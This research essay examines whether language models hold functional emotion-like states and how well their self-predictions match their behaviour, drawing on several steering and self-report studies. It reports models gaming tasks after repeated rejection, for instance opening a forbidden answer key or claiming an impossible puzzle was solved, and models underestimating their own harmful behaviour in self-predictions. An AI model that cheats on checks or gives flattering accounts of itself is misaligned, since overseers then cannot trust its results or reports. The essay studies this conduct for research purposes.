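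Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested whether repeated rejection makes Gemma more likely to misbehave. They rejected its answers seven times or gave it seven neutral replies, then offered it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved in 49% of cases after neutral replies and 65% after rejections. After adjusting for the number of rejections, an increase of one standard deviation in activity along either the frustration or the desperation vector was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour.

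This state depends on history, but it is less clear that it shifts many trade-offs or that the vectors cause the misbehaviour. Nearly all of the increase in misbehaviour came from opening the answer key, and rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors. Steering with the "desperation" vector slightly reduced misbehaviour, by about as much as steering in a random direction did, but Jhaveri and colleagues steered only weakly, so an effect may still exist. Gemma stopped expressing frustration after one neutral turn, although its scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated.

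Rejection also gives a model information. Seven failures give Gemma good evidence that honest methods won't work, and that evidence might lead even a perfectly calm agent to weigh the answer key differently. The effect of information is even harder to separate from that of an internal state in *Under Pressure* (2026), which varies the emotional tone of one message during a coding task. The "pressure" message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable, so a model that takes the shortcut may simply be acting on that permission.

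Some studies rely on questionnaires alone. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 reported more anxiety after reading traumatic stories. Mindfulness exercises then lowered the reported anxiety, though not to its original level. This shows that earlier text affects later answers about anxiety. A model could give such answers because anxious replies usually follow traumatic stories, without making its other choices any differently. The University of Zurich's account of the study said the effects on performance and on longer conversations were not yet known.

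### State, belief or role

A vector that steers behaviour may still not be an analogue of a visceral state. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Williams points out that it could be a preference, a belief about how well things are going, or part of how the model plays a character. For example, the model uses the same vectors from Sofroniew and colleagues' work for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, so these vectors may represent feelings that the model attributes to someone without having them itself.

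Williams makes a similar objection to an experiment by Han and colleagues, who trained a small model to move through a maze of emojis, some of which brought rewards and others penalties. By contrasting good and bad outcomes, they found a direction in the model's activations. Steering towards the bad end made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests, and prone to going back over its reasoning on unrelated tasks. It had the same effects in a copy that had not been trained on the maze. This direction comes close to being a variable that shifts many decisions together, but Williams notes that a cool-headed chess player can also keep track of how a game is going without feeling much about it.

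The distinction matters less here than it does to Williams, who asks whether language models have states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure. A lasting, general expectation of failure could change many choices and still meet the four criteria for an analogue. Williams's objection is more serious if the state belongs to a character the model is playing, because an instruction to play a different character could then replace the state at once. None of these experiments shows all four properties in one variable. The Claude experiments give the strongest evidence of what happens when researchers alter the state, and the Gemma experiments give the strongest evidence of how a conversation produces it.

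Williams also discusses work by Gilg and colleagues that bears on the one-function account. They found a direction that tracked how much a model preferred each task, and steering along it could make Gemma choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. This resembles a common scale of value, but removing the direction barely changed Gemma's ordinary choices, and steering had no effect in a larger model.

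### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a hypothesis about how training might produce something like separate drives. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it as the view that human values are "shards", or influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. For example, when a person visits a friend and is rewarded by the friend's smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the visit, and similar situations later bring those thoughts back. Udell and Noosphere89 apply the same idea to artificial networks, where reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and makes them more likely to become active again on similar inputs.

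On this view, an agent trained with a single reward could end up with several values, or shards, and its choices would depend on which ones the situation had activated. A shard is closer to a drive that a visceral state or cue activates than to the state itself.

The post *shard theory is it true for humans* criticises shard theory for giving too little weight to the structure of the brain. It argues that a dog's brain would be poorly suited to learning to walk in a human body, whatever rewards it received. By the same reasoning, two artificial networks with different designs might learn different values from the same training. The theory is also hard to test without a way to identify and count shards in a network. If a researcher can add another shard whenever a choice is surprising, the theory can be made to fit any choice, as can a utility function with unlimited states.

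### The two-by-two design for a language model

Read and van Leeuwen varied office workers' hunger both when they chose and when they would eat. The corresponding design for a language model varies its state both when it predicts and when it acts. The actual rates of misbehaviour in the table come from Jhaveri and colleagues' results for Gemma, but the forecasts are invented.

| State when predicting | State when acting | Actual rate | Forecast with an empathy gap | Forecast with a flattering bias |
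|---|---|---|---|---|
| After neutral replies | After neutral replies | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| After neutral replies | After rejections | 65% | 57% | 50% |
| After rejections | After neutral replies | 49% | 57% | 34% |
| After rejections | After rejections | 65% | 65% | 50% |

The model with an empathy gap predicts its behaviour correctly when its state will stay the same, but predicts only half the change in its behaviour when its state will change, which corresponds to an α of 0.5. The model with a flattering bias underestimates its misbehaviour by 15 points regardless of its present state. Researchers who asked the models about their behaviour after rejections only while they were calm could not distinguish the two, because both would give underestimates.

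The existing studies cover only parts of this table. The largest one on self-prediction, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), suggests that at least the flattering bias is real. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user's objections, lie under pressure or misuse a tool, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour in nine sets of tests. When the models were given only a description of the situations, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

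But the predictions were just as accurate when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general", with a correlation of 0.28. Averaging other models' self-predictions gave 0.35. The predictions seem to reflect a rough general picture of how AI systems behave, with little information about what is peculiar to each model. Frontier models predicted their own behavior no better than smaller models did. In some tests, all the models behaved similarly, so there was little model-specific behavior to predict, but in others most of the reliable variation was specific to each model.

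On harmful behaviours, the models' predictions about themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those about AI agents in general. People who overestimate their self-control make a similar error. But nothing in this study changed the models' state between predicting and acting, so the error isn't evidence of an empathy gap.

### The same state while reporting and acting

A change of state can't fully explain a mismatch between a model's reports and its behaviour if the mismatch occurs even when the state stays the same. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested for such a mismatch in four models by applying the same steering while each model answered questionnaires about its attitude to risk and while it played two gambling games.

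Vectors based on descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but the gambling in none of 40. Vectors based on a model's own choices in a game changed the gambling in all 16 comparisons but changed the answers very little. Combining the two kinds could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

A matching state is therefore not enough to make a model's report accurate. These models' answers about risk seem to depend largely on something other than what drives their gambling. The vectors that changed gambling kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. This would be expected if values are tied to contexts, as in shard theory, but the vectors may just have picked up features of each game.

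Ferrara asked the simpler question of whether models can report a state they are in. He steered them along the pain direction while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Because a model could answer correctly just by rereading the altered text, Ferrara also showed each model its earlier answer with the steering off. The smaller models could detect almost nothing from the active state beyond what they could infer from the text. Keeping the steering on during the question made little difference.

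However, a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness using the models' activations with at least 98% accuracy, and after extra training the smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task. Hungry people generally know they are hungry but misjudge how much the hunger matters. A model that can't report its state at all has a more basic problem. Ferrara did not, however, ask the models to predict their later choices.

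### Missing context, role-play or a poor self-model

A model may act differently from how it predicted because it lacks the earlier context. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game. When the behavioural test followed in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 on tests of risk taking, honesty and giving in to others, about as high as in people. In separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to others collapsed, apparently because the models could no longer see and follow their earlier answers.

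Vague questions don't fully explain the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even when the scenarios closely matched the self-report statements. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, replaced questions designed for people with ones about typical habits of language models. The models' answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of what the models did. Long-windedness was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

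A model may also be role-playing when it predicts its behaviour, answering as its assigned character would and then acting on other influences. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues found that giving models a detailed persona made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match. To test for role-play, researchers could change the persona during the prediction, the action or both. If only the prediction follows the persona, the model is describing a character. If the behaviour follows it too, the role affects what the model does, and the prediction may be accurate.

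To control for missing context, researchers can show the predicting model the whole conversation in which it will later act. But reading seven rejections may put a calm model into the state it is supposed to predict from the outside. An office worker, by contrast, doesn't get much hungrier by reading that it will be five o'clock. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the text identical and changing the state through steering. They would steer during the prediction, the action, both or neither, and tell the model which condition to expect when it acts. As a further control, they could steer in a random direction that disrupts the model's output equally, as Ferrara did.

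Researchers would also need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing important has changed. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested the model OLMo-3 in scenarios chosen because of how it had acted in them, and found that 19% of the time it took the action it had separately judged wrong. In matching scenarios without the pressure, it still did so 10% of the time. About half of the apparent conflict between judgement and action could therefore be due to inconsistent answers and the change from judging to acting.

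If a model's predictions about itself still differ from its behaviour after controlling for context, role and random variation, the most likely explanation is a poor self-model. A final check is to compare its predictions with those of an outside observer who has the same information. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour and gave another model, acting as an analyst, the same record. The analyst's predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions, so the models were not making full use of the record. Training them on such records improved some specific predictions, but it also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.
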